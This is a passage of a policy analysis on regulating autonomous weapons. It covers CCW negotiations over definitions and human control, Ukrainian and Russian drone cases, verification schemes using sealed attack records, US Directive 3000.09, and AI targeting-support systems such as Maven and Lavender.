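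| System | "Is capable of" (adopted) | Designed or mainly used to kill (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires on missiles automatically but could also hit a crewed aircraft | In | Out |
| Interceptor that can hit only rockets and shells | Out, because it cannot kill in the normal course | Out |
| Battery that engages crewed aircraft automatically | In | Disputed, since its owner can call its main function defensive |
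| Drone that searches an area for tanks | In | Disputed, since its maker can say it targets vehicles |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | In | In |
| Missile that homes in on one tank an officer has chosen | Out | Out |

Air defence can kill people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A test based on the system's purpose might have excluded the Patriot, which was meant to protect troops from missiles and hostile aircraft.

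The capability test is harder to apply to a system with several modes. When the crew must approve every launch, the system does not act autonomously. But the same system may also have an automatic mode that removes this step, and on a literal reading it is then capable of autonomous attack even if no one ever uses that mode. A party could avoid this result by reading the definition as covering a system only while it runs in automatic mode. Negotiators would probably have to settle the point in a treaty.

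Including air defence in the definition does not make it unlawful, because the rules that follow are mostly conduct rules. A warship's air-defence gun fires at fast objects close to the ship, usually far from civilians, and the crew can turn it off. It would already meet most of the December draft's limits on targets, area and duration. If a ban used the same definition, navies would have to scrap these guns, which are their last line of defence against missiles. Negotiators can therefore accept a wide definition when they plan to regulate the weapons but need a narrow one for a ban. The December draft left room for adjustment by mentioning the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

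Sari raises a different problem with the definition. Earlier drafts required the technological components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station sending data to a missile battery that can fire without it. In a modern network, different sensors may find, confirm and pass on a target each time, so "operating together" could cover a changing set of devices that nobody can list in advance. States might then have to legally review a radar or a data-processing program because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon.

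In den Bosch had told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. That is plausibly what delegates intended, but Sari is right that the words are looser. A wide reading is not necessarily bad, because the software that identifies targets may run on a server far from the weapon, and a review of the weapon alone would miss that software, which is the part most likely to make a mistake.

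### "Specific group of targets"

The definition also has to separate autonomous weapons from ordinary guided missiles, which steer themselves to a target after launch. The negotiators agreed that the definition should exclude a missile aimed at a target that people have chosen. They disagreed about how to treat a missile when people have chosen more than one target.

The draft excluded weapons aimed at a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Bangladesh, Colombia and others preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued, according to a United Nations transcript of 31 August, that "specific group" might describe a category, such as all enemy tanks, and let the weapon choose among them. "Group of specific targets" would make clear that a person had chosen every one. Spain thought the extra word added nothing, and the chair kept his own word order.

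He settled the question by recording an interpretation that the phrase refers to a grouping that the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the personnel choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects in that class to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon.

If a reconnaissance drone finds twelve tanks parked in a field and an officer launches missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the missiles fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because the officer has identified the formation. If she instead sends drones to attack any tank they find in the valley before noon, she has chosen a class of target and a place, so the drones are autonomous weapons. The two orders could sound similar, and an investigator might need the mission data to tell which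 one she gave.

The chair's recorded reading also includes no time limit. Ireland pointed out that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. The twelve tanks, for example, may have driven into a village before the missiles arrive. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama showed interest. The chair's reading is also an oral statement about a working definition, so a government that prefers a wider exclusion can later deny having agreed to it.

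### Is existing law enough?

Russia, the United States and Türkiye object to new binding rules, but on somewhat different grounds. The week after the report's adoption, Russia told a preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that human control helps ensure compliance but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

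The United States and Russia both hold that existing law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. U.S. policy does not prohibit these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that it does. The Defense Department's directive defines them as systems that can select and engage targets without further human action, so the United States objects less to a definition than to the duties that might follow from it.

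Türkiye's position was the most detailed. On 4 September it agreed to join the consensus on condition that the text created no new legal obligations. It read every "must" as a reference to duties that each state already had, noting that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It did not accept that the provisions stated customary law, which would bind it without a treaty. It also did not accept that "control" required a person to direct the weapon at every phase, or that the group's work should lead towards a binding instrument. It did not want anything in the report to require states to share source code or training data.

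The case for relying on existing law is quite strong on targeting, since the targeting rules apply to any technology. Much of the new text repeats those rules, which suggests that most states agree on the basic law.

The argument for relying on existing law is weaker on human control. If that law clearly specified how much control an autonomous weapon requires, governments should have been able to write it down easily. Instead they argued over the wording for three years, and two of the most important supporters of existing law declined to treat any particular degree of control as an obligation. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Disagreement alone does not prove that a treaty is necessary, since armies already live with differences over proportionality. But proportionality has a long history of training, military manuals and trials behind it, while commanders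 have little shared practice on how long to let an autonomous weapon search for targets.

China took a position between Russia, which claimed that no new rules were needed, and Austria, which demanded immediate negotiations. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW but wanted a mandate acceptable to every party.

### The case for a ban on targeting people

The ICRC wants a legally binding, two-tier instrument with a more substantial first tier of prohibitions. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it asked for restrictions that include limiting targets to military objectives by nature. It has also long sought to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict.

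The proposed ban follows the reasoning of the Ottawa Convention, whose definition of an anti-personnel mine depends on a person setting it off. An autonomous weapon that fires when its sensors detect a human figure is similar, although it can move and choose between people. The ICRC adds the words "or used" so that the ban also covers a weapon built to attack vehicles but later set to look for people on foot. The laser and incendiary protocols rely on design alone, so they do not cover weapons repurposed in this way.

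This rule would be much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. States could keep missile defences and anti-tank drones, even though these may kill crews, because their sensors are designed to detect machines. The rule would also be easier to apply than a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, since a reviewer could examine what a system's software is designed to detect.

Supporters argue that people are the hardest targets to identify as lawful. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender have the same shape, and often the same uniform, as soldiers who are still fighting, but attacking them is a crime. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals. Many fighters in civil wars wear no uniform. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also objects to machines that reduce people to data, which it calls "digital dehumanisation". That objection would apply even if the software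 made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The main argument against the ban is that these weapons are militarily useful. Infantry make up a large part of the attacks in Ukraine, and a drone that can find them after losing its radio link is valuable to either side. Critics can also ask why the law should let a soldier kill an enemy with a rifle but forbid a machine to do it with the same bullet. The argument about surrender is only a partial answer, because a soldier firing artillery at a distant trench cannot see anyone surrendering either. The case for the ban would be strongest if autonomous weapons were likely to kill many more protected persons than artillery, but governments have released little evidence that would settle this.

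Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that prohibits some systems and requires meaningful human control over all the others. Human Rights Watch, one of its founders, says the campaign includes 270 organisations and points out that human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war. Police or border guards could also use autonomous weapons, and a CCW protocol would not cover that. In its September statement, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made but was good enough to start negotiations.

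### Can machines follow the targeting rules?

The December draft stated that IHL imposes its duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On this view, the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make the legal judgements, so she must know enough about what it will do, and where, to make them. The weapon itself does not have to apply distinction or proportionality, which opponents of autonomous weapons often argue software cannot do.

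How well an officer can judge distinction and proportionality before launching a weapon depends on the target and the place. A naval gun firing at missiles in the open sea raises almost no question of distinction and rarely one of proportionality. A drone searching for tanks in a desert is still fairly predictable, although it may attack a wreck or a decoy. In a city, the same drone may find a tank beside people at a bus stop who were not there when the officer launched it. Software could perhaps count them, but judging whether their deaths would be excessive also requires knowing the military value of destroying that tank at that moment. That value depends on a battle plan that the drone may not have and that may have changed.

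Defenders answer that human soldiers also judge badly. They get tired and frightened, and may shoot first to save their own lives. A machine can hold its fire without risking anyone on its own side, which supports Russia's claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. But this benefit depends on the system's design and orders. An army could also set the software to attack on weak evidence, and thousands of copies would repeat the same mistake.

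Limits on time, area and target type respond to both arguments, because they do not assume that machines are always worse than soldiers and they shorten the period in which the officer's judgement can go out of date. The hardest question is how precisely a rule should set these limits. No single time limit would suit both a submarine hunt and a street battle, so the drafters kept to an open standard, under which people must be able to adequately anticipate the weapon's effects.

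### Who answers for a mistake

In den Bosch told Reuters in March that some governments wanted new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability. A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge. If an officer activates a properly tested weapon and an unforeseen software fault causes it to destroy a school bus, the officer, the programmer and the manufacturer may all have committed no crime.

The same thing can happen when an ordinary bomb's guidance kit fails. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of what any individual knew, and may owe compensation. Governments that consider existing law sufficient can therefore argue that there is no legal gap. But state responsibility seldom leads to payment during a war and does not deter individual officers. Autonomous weapons could also make blameless errors more common, because their software can fail in ways that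 neither its users nor its makers understand.

The conduct rules could make prosecution easier. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that an officer knew a drone would misidentify a bus. If a binding rule required the officer to limit the drone's area and time of operation, the prosecutor could check whether she had done so. Under the December draft, states "must ensure individual accountability" and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. In September the chair revised the last paragraphs of the draft to reflect differences in national obligations, and said he had kept one of them to its essentials "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This left each government more freedom to decide how to investigate its own forces.

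### The November 2026 conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes. Russia wanted a new group that would remain a forum for discussion.

Support for negotiations had grown over the previous year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by the final session the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, according to a Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026). The wider count of states that wanted binding rules stood at 98 midway through the conference,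 according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

The conference ended on 21 November without the mandate these states had sought. By consensus and without a vote, the parties accepted a two-year mandate that replaces "negotiate" with "elaborate" and leaves the legal status of the result open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the outcome as the least the 128 parties could agree on. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both attribute the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

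The change of verb is a loss for the supporters, but its effect is uncertain. In 2002 the CCW's parties mandated negotiations on an "instrument" about explosive remnants of war, without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In 2007 they agreed to "negotiate" on cluster munitions, but by 2011 they had adopted nothing. In both cases, the willingness of the main military powers mattered more than the wording of the mandate. The United States and Russia can now take part in the talks for two more years without promising to accept a treaty.

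### Routes around the consensus rule

A majority of the CCW's parties can require the UN Secretary-General to call a conference on a new protocol, but they have not done so for autonomous weapons. The CCW has 128 parties, so a majority is 65, and the campaign counted 66 that were ready to negotiate. However, some of these states may not want to force the issue, and the conference would have to adopt the protocol without a vote, as with the original Convention. A majority could therefore start negotiations but would probably still need the consent of the main military powers to finish them.

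No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved the text that became resolution 80/57 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, although the United States had voted for the first resolution on the subject in 2023. The Assembly could open treaty negotiations by a similar majority. It opened negotiations on nuclear weapons by majority vote, and they led in 2017 to a ban that no nuclear power has joined.

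The Arms Trade Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked its adoption at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Most states had already accepted the text, and the objectors were not the largest arms producers. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face objections from the United States and Russia, so adopting it the same way would leave out two of the states it most needs to restrain.

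Willing governments could also negotiate on their own, as others did in Ottawa and Oslo. They could restore the ban on manufacture and transfer, adopt the ICRC's rule against targeting people and allow decisions by a two-thirds vote. Russia considers talks outside the CCW counterproductive, and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. The British view has some merit because a separate treaty could give the main producers a reason to stop negotiating in Geneva. But Bangladesh warned in the expert group that delay could let technology and strategy overtake what governments had already agreed.

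Whichever forum they choose, governments can start from the September text. The group adopted it by consensus, so the United States and Russia have accepted its capability-based definition as a working description. They could still reject that definition in a treaty, but they would have to explain why they had accepted it in the report.

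## Autonomous weapons: checking compliance with a ban or a conduct rule

The text the expert group adopted in September 2026 largely leaves each state to investigate its own forces. Other governments could check compliance themselves only if an autonomous attack left evidence they could find and read. The war in Ukraine has produced the first public cases.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Weapons already in service that can attack on their own include ships' air-defence guns and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Sari (2026) groups the Israeli Harpy and HAROP munitions with the Phalanx, an American air-defence gun for ships.

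Most autonomy in Ukraine is more limited. With terminal guidance, a pilot flies a small drone by remote control, finds a target on the video feed and locks the software onto it. The software then steers the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, a drone that can do only this falls outside the agreed definition. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was the only way the two armies had used machine vision at scale up to August 2026. The evidence for terminal guidance is good because its use is now routine.

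In June 2026 a report appeared that Ukraine had used fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten quadcopters had attacked the soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in a "Terminator mode". According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and killed soldiers without a human deciding to attack.

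The evidence for this test is weak. It comes from one man who sells drones, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. The claim that soldiers died rests on observations from later flights by piloted drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The account is still plausible. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, although Ukraine officially fields no such weapons.

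The evidence is better for a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russia sent about six Molniyas, which are cheap fixed-wing drones. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and air defence crews had detected no radio signals from them. The drones carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images that guided the drones and the code showing which kinds of object they would attack, reportedly including propane tanks.

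Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the investigators all worked for one side in the war, and the reporters photographed the computers in two other drones rather than the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering at the end, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. The conclusion that software chose the target therefore depends on the code, which outsiders know only from the Ukrainian account.

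Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, Russia could argue that the drone was not autonomous under the agreed definition. Its operators chose the petrol station, and the software chose a tank within it. If the station was the target, the software only decided where to hit it. If each tank was a separate target, Russia could still call the tanks a "specific group of targets" that its personnel had determined in advance.

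### One drone with two settings

A hypothetical quadcopter carries a camera, a radio, a warhead and a small computer running software that recognises lorries, tanks and people. In one setting, the drone sends the operator a picture and dives only after she presses a key. In the other, it dives as soon as the software is confident enough of a match. Changing the setting takes seconds and leaves no mark on the outside. The drone destroys a lorry on a village road and kills two people walking past.

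The table shows what different investigators could learn about this drone under three possible rules.

| Rule | Inspector at the depot, before the attack | Enemy with the wreckage | Court with the attacker's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Little, unless the army lets her read the software | That the autonomous setting exists, if the memory survives and is readable | Whether the army installed the setting and used it |
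| Ban on those that target people | That the software recognises people, but perhaps not why | Whether people are on the list of targets, if the memory is readable | What the drone was aiming at |
| Conduct rule requiring human judgement and control | How the army trains operators and what their controls let them do | Perhaps the setting and search area, but little about what the operator knew | Her orders, video and timing, from which it must judge whether her control was adequate |

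Under a ban on all autonomous weapons, having an autonomous setting could be a violation in itself, because the agreed definition covers whatever a system is capable of. A single readable computer from a crashed drone could prove the breach, regardless of whom the drone had killed. Proving that an army has no such setting is far harder, since it could load different software after an inspector left. Communications of the ACM also predicts that armies will hide their use of autonomy in attacks.

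An inspector checking a ban on targeting people would have to see how the software responds when it recognises a person, because it may be designed to attack people or to hold fire when they are near, as a careful army would want. The deaths on the road would not breach this ban if the drone was aiming at the lorry, and the attacker could claim this whenever a vehicle was close by. The ban would be easier to enforce against an army whose drones repeatedly hit people on foot in open fields.

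Under the conduct rule, the autonomous setting may be lawful, so finding it in the wreckage does little to prove a violation. A court would have to ask what limits the operator set, what she knew about the road at that hour and whether she could have called the drone back. Human Rights Watch (2026) singled out paragraph 36 of the September draft, which lists oversight by a "responsible chain of command" among the elements of human control. Investigators could not tell from the wreckage whether the organisation using the drone had provided that oversight.

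The setting may not determine whether the deaths were unlawful, because the ordinary targeting rules apply to the operator in either setting. If she confirmed the strike half a second after the picture appeared, she may have done no more to protect the two walkers than the software would have.

### Sealed records of each attack

Most proposals accept that nobody can prove a weapon has no autonomous setting. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) judged such proof "virtually impossible" in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They thought armies would find the necessary software inspections far too intrusive, and proposed checking after each attack that a person had ordered it.

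Their method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records the video that the operator sees, a view of her hands on the controls, her commands, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. When she orders an attack, a device at the station calculates a hash of this record and stores it with the time. The device is a "glass box", because its design would be public.
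3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits, while the army keeps the records.
5. If someone later questions an attack, the organisation asks for the record and calculates the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

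*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the scheme for weapons that destroy themselves, which include most of the small drones in Ukraine. The drone would send its data to the control station just before impact, and the station would calculate both codes. The organisation would choose attacks to check at random or after a complaint. It would wait months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records would no longer help the enemy. The paper also lists warning signs that could prompt a request, such as a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that splits into more groups than the army could have operators for.

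The scheme would require little extra, because armies already record their remotely controlled attacks. It also puts the burden of proof on the attacker. If an army cannot produce a matching record for one of its drones, other governments have reason to suspect it.

However, a hash shows only that a record has not changed since the army sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. An army could stage the video, or keep a second stock of drones without glass boxes. An enemy who recovered one of these unregistered drones could expose the second stock, but only if the drone survived and others trusted the enemy's account.

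Jamming is probably the biggest practical obstacle. If it cuts the link after the operator has confirmed the target, the drone cannot send its last data. An army that obeyed the rule would then have many incomplete records, and one that broke it could blame jamming for the gaps in its records. Armies most want autonomy where jamming is heaviest, so the records would be least reliable where other states most needed them.

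The scheme would also expose military information. Each code comes with a time, so a thief who stole the database would learn how many attacks an army had made and when, although the scheme's designers say the thief would find only "strings of gibberish". The full records would show how well the army's sensors work and how its crews operate, and a delay of a year would not make that harmless in a long war.

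Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the codes, and an army accused of an autonomous attack could ask the intermediary to confirm that the army's recording was authentic. A government could clear itself this way, but it could still decline to ask after attacks it wants to hide.

### Inspecting hardware and limiting visible features

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, since an inspector can see weapon mounts and the lack of a cockpit. Altmann thinks it is too late for that, because around 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up. He still wants states to exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, accept base inspections and let observers watch exercises, much as European states once did for tanks.

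The main difficulty is that the same drone can be lawful or unlawful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Software emits nothing comparable, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure.

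Inspectors could learn something from communications equipment. A drone needs a radio or a spool of fibre-optic cable to receive a last-minute confirmation from an operator. A depot full of armed drones with cameras and computers but neither kind of link would be hard to explain, though missiles that fly to fixed coordinates would need an exception. An army could easily cheat by fitting a radio and programming the drone to ignore it. Detailed inspection of the radios would also help an enemy learn how to jam them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives this as a general reason why states resist transparency, since what reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses.

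Gubrud and Altmann expected testing to expose violations, because powerful autonomous weapons would need large trials that a state could not easily hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add routine inspections of the sites where companies develop and make such weapons, backed by national intelligence. Evidence from Ukraine is mixed. Ukrainian officials say they have tracked Russian autonomous test flights over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, but only because Russia was testing on their city. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the test near Chasiv Yar stayed out of public view for about two years.

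A treaty could instead limit features that inspectors can measure, whoever controls the weapon:

- **Size.** A minimum size for armed drones would outlaw the small ones best suited to hunting individuals. Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that by 2015 possible platforms ranged from quadcopters three centimetres across to full-sized drones carrying missiles, so no limit on size would separate autonomous weapons from the rest. It would also take away the cheap remotely controlled drones on which both armies in Ukraine rely.
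- **Range or flight time.** A short flight limits how long a drone can search and how far conditions can change after launch. Soldiers could get round the limit by fitting a larger battery, and testing the range would tell other states how far the weapon can reach.
- **Target type.** The list of targets is in the software, but the warhead gives some evidence, since one built to pierce armour is an odd choice for attacking people. Workshops near the front can change warheads in minutes.

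These limits resemble the weight thresholds in the cluster munitions treaty. They are easy to check in peacetime, but they would restrict many lawful weapons to catch some unlawful ones.

### Demonstrations and proposals from 2025–2026

States could also volunteer evidence. Patton and Podvig, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, call one approach "demonstrative verification", a term they apply in *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025) to arms control, disarmament and space security.

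A government might invite foreign officers to watch the quadcopter find a lorry, stop and wait for the operator. The demonstration would prove that the confirmation setting works, but it would not rule out other settings. Demonstrations would be more convincing for limits that the hardware imposes, such as a motor that runs out of power after ten minutes. Observers of the quadcopter would also learn at what distance its camera recognises a lorry, which an army might prefer to keep secret.

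Much recent work on checking AI agreements deals with large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI, including on-chip monitoring, taps on data-centre networks and whistleblower programmes. It suggests that states might define limits on military models by the data developers use, such as weapons data, but acknowledges that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. The computers in the Molniya drones are evidence of this. Nvidia says it does not sell these computers in Russia but cannot track each one through resellers.

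Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these layers for autonomous weapons. A secret setting needs programmers to write it, testers to try it and crews to use it, and any of them could report it. A government at war can imprison anyone who does, so whistleblowing works better in some countries than in others.

### Legal reviews and what testing can show

Under existing law, the main check before an army fields a weapon is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Nobody knows exactly how many states carry out these reviews, since they need not publish them. Estimates from the 2010s put the number with a known review procedure at no more than about twenty, although the Protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States reviews its weapons without being a party. Many smaller states buy their weapons abroad and may rely on the seller's assurances.

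Reviewers traditionally dealt with hardware and with software that stayed the same after the army fielded it. *Compliance by Design II*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, explains why learning systems are harder to review. Reviewers often cannot tell how such a system reaches its decisions, and it may behave unexpectedly under electronic attack. They need far more testing to predict its behaviour across the conditions in which commanders will use it.

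Checking a drone's error rate could take thousands of tests. Suppose that a drone identifies 300 test targets without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a reviewer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 tests without a mistake. After a software update that changes how the drone recognises targets, she would in principle have to repeat the tests.

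The calculation also assumes that the test targets resemble those in the war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An enemy will also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose, with decoys, camouflage and jamming. Tests of cluster munitions, which are much simpler devices, failed to predict how they performed in Lebanon.

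Testing is still worthwhile if reviewers draw narrow conclusions from it. They could approve the drone for use against tanks in open country in daylight, because that is what the army tested, and forbid its use in towns. These limits would then become a conduct rule for commanders. Only the reviewing state could enforce the rule unless it published the conditions, which would reveal to the enemy where the drone performs badly.

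### US policy under Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that systems allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. Under the 2023 version, most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised weapons that defend ships or bases. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

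The directive depends mostly on the word "appropriate" but leaves its meaning fairly open. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum asks the department to state more clearly when a person may be out of the loop, especially under heavy jamming. Gubrud and Altmann made a related complaint about the 2012 version, which relied on the operator "selecting" a target. They asked whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target or could say "Go" when the machine offered only one.

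*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for urgent defence. Companies would also have to show that their systems met standards on oversight and robustness before winning a contract. Investigators could use a time log to check compliance with the five-second minimum, but not with a standard such as "appropriate". An operator could still meet the minimum while looking at the wrong part of the screen. The rule suits the quadcopter's confirmation setting but does little to limit a drone that an officer releases to search a valley for an hour.

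The directive is an internal US government check. Foreign governments cannot inspect how officials apply it, and a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. It is becoming more important in practice because the US military set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*

### Investigating an attack

After an attack, a state has a duty to investigate possible war crimes by its own forces. The victims' side can examine only what lands on its territory. At Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian team read the drones' maps and target code without any help from Russia. The team was unusually lucky that some drones failed to explode and that their makers had not encrypted the computers. Russia could add encryption with a software update. Mako warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

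The Ukrainian team also could not recover the facts that matter most under the targeting rules: who ordered the attack, why they considered a petrol station a military objective and what they expected to happen to people near it. Autonomous targeting may not have caused the deaths, since the drone killed people after hitting a building on the way to its target. A piloted drone that crashed there would raise most of the same legal questions.

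A conduct rule could therefore concentrate on the order the officer gives at launch. The order would state the search area, the time limit, the permitted targets and what the officer knew about civilians there, and the army could seal a copy with a hash. Jamming would not interrupt this record, because it would not depend on a radio link to the drone. For the strike on the village road, a court could see whether the officer had allowed attacks on lorries in an inhabited place at that hour. She could still write a careful order and then launch the drone with different settings, and the court would need the drone's own memory to find out.

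## AI decision support: targets recommended by software

With AI decision support, an officer sees the target the software recommends and must approve any strike on it. The software therefore falls outside the CCW expert group's working description of an autonomous weapon, which is not an agreed legal definition. The legal question is whether the officer's approval counts as a decision.

### From data to a list of targets

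The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the US military, is an example of such software. Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes its use in the American and Israeli air campaign of early 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on enemy positions into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a plan of attack, including which munitions to use.

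Software can also find targets, either by recognising objects in images or by combining many weak clues into a score for a person or building. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. The technology news site The Decoder puts the number of suggested targets on the first day at about 1,000.

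People check the targets at several stages. In American practice, intelligence analysts assess whether the information about a target is sound. Staff officers and lawyers then consider whether an attack would be lawful and useful, and estimate the civilian harm, before a commander authorises the strike. Planners also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

For a fixed building, most of these checks may happen years before a war, and the target is then stored in a database. For a rocket launcher that has just appeared, they may have to happen within minutes. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software, and whose legal officer has thirty seconds to advise her.

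### Lavender

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It describes a system that drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's 2.3 million people and scored most of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The developers had trained the system on data about known members, and it looked for people with similar habits, such as changing phones every few months or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak, the list of suspected members held 37,000 people.

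According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. About two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval to use the lists for junior militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. According to The Conversation, a separate program alerted the army when a marked man went home, often to his family.

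If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list (10%) should not have been there. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, so five officers working eight hours a day could finish in just over five days. Checking the target's sex would remove any women the software had marked by mistake but would leave every wrongly marked man on the list.

The figure of 3,700 is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true number could, through chance alone, be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,000. The error rate also depends on the score the army required to mark someone, because a lower threshold gives a longer list with more mistakes. The sample was checked against the army's own standard for belonging to an armed group, which may have included some people whom the law protects. The system sometimes marked police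 officers and civil defence workers. The number of people wrongly killed is unknown, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours.

The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but rejected most of this account. The Cove quotes the army describing the system as a database "whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and calling the figures "baseless in fact". The army also denied using AI to identify militants and said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. The officers were anonymous, and the army has published no records that would resolve the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true if the directives existed and officers under pressure ignored them.

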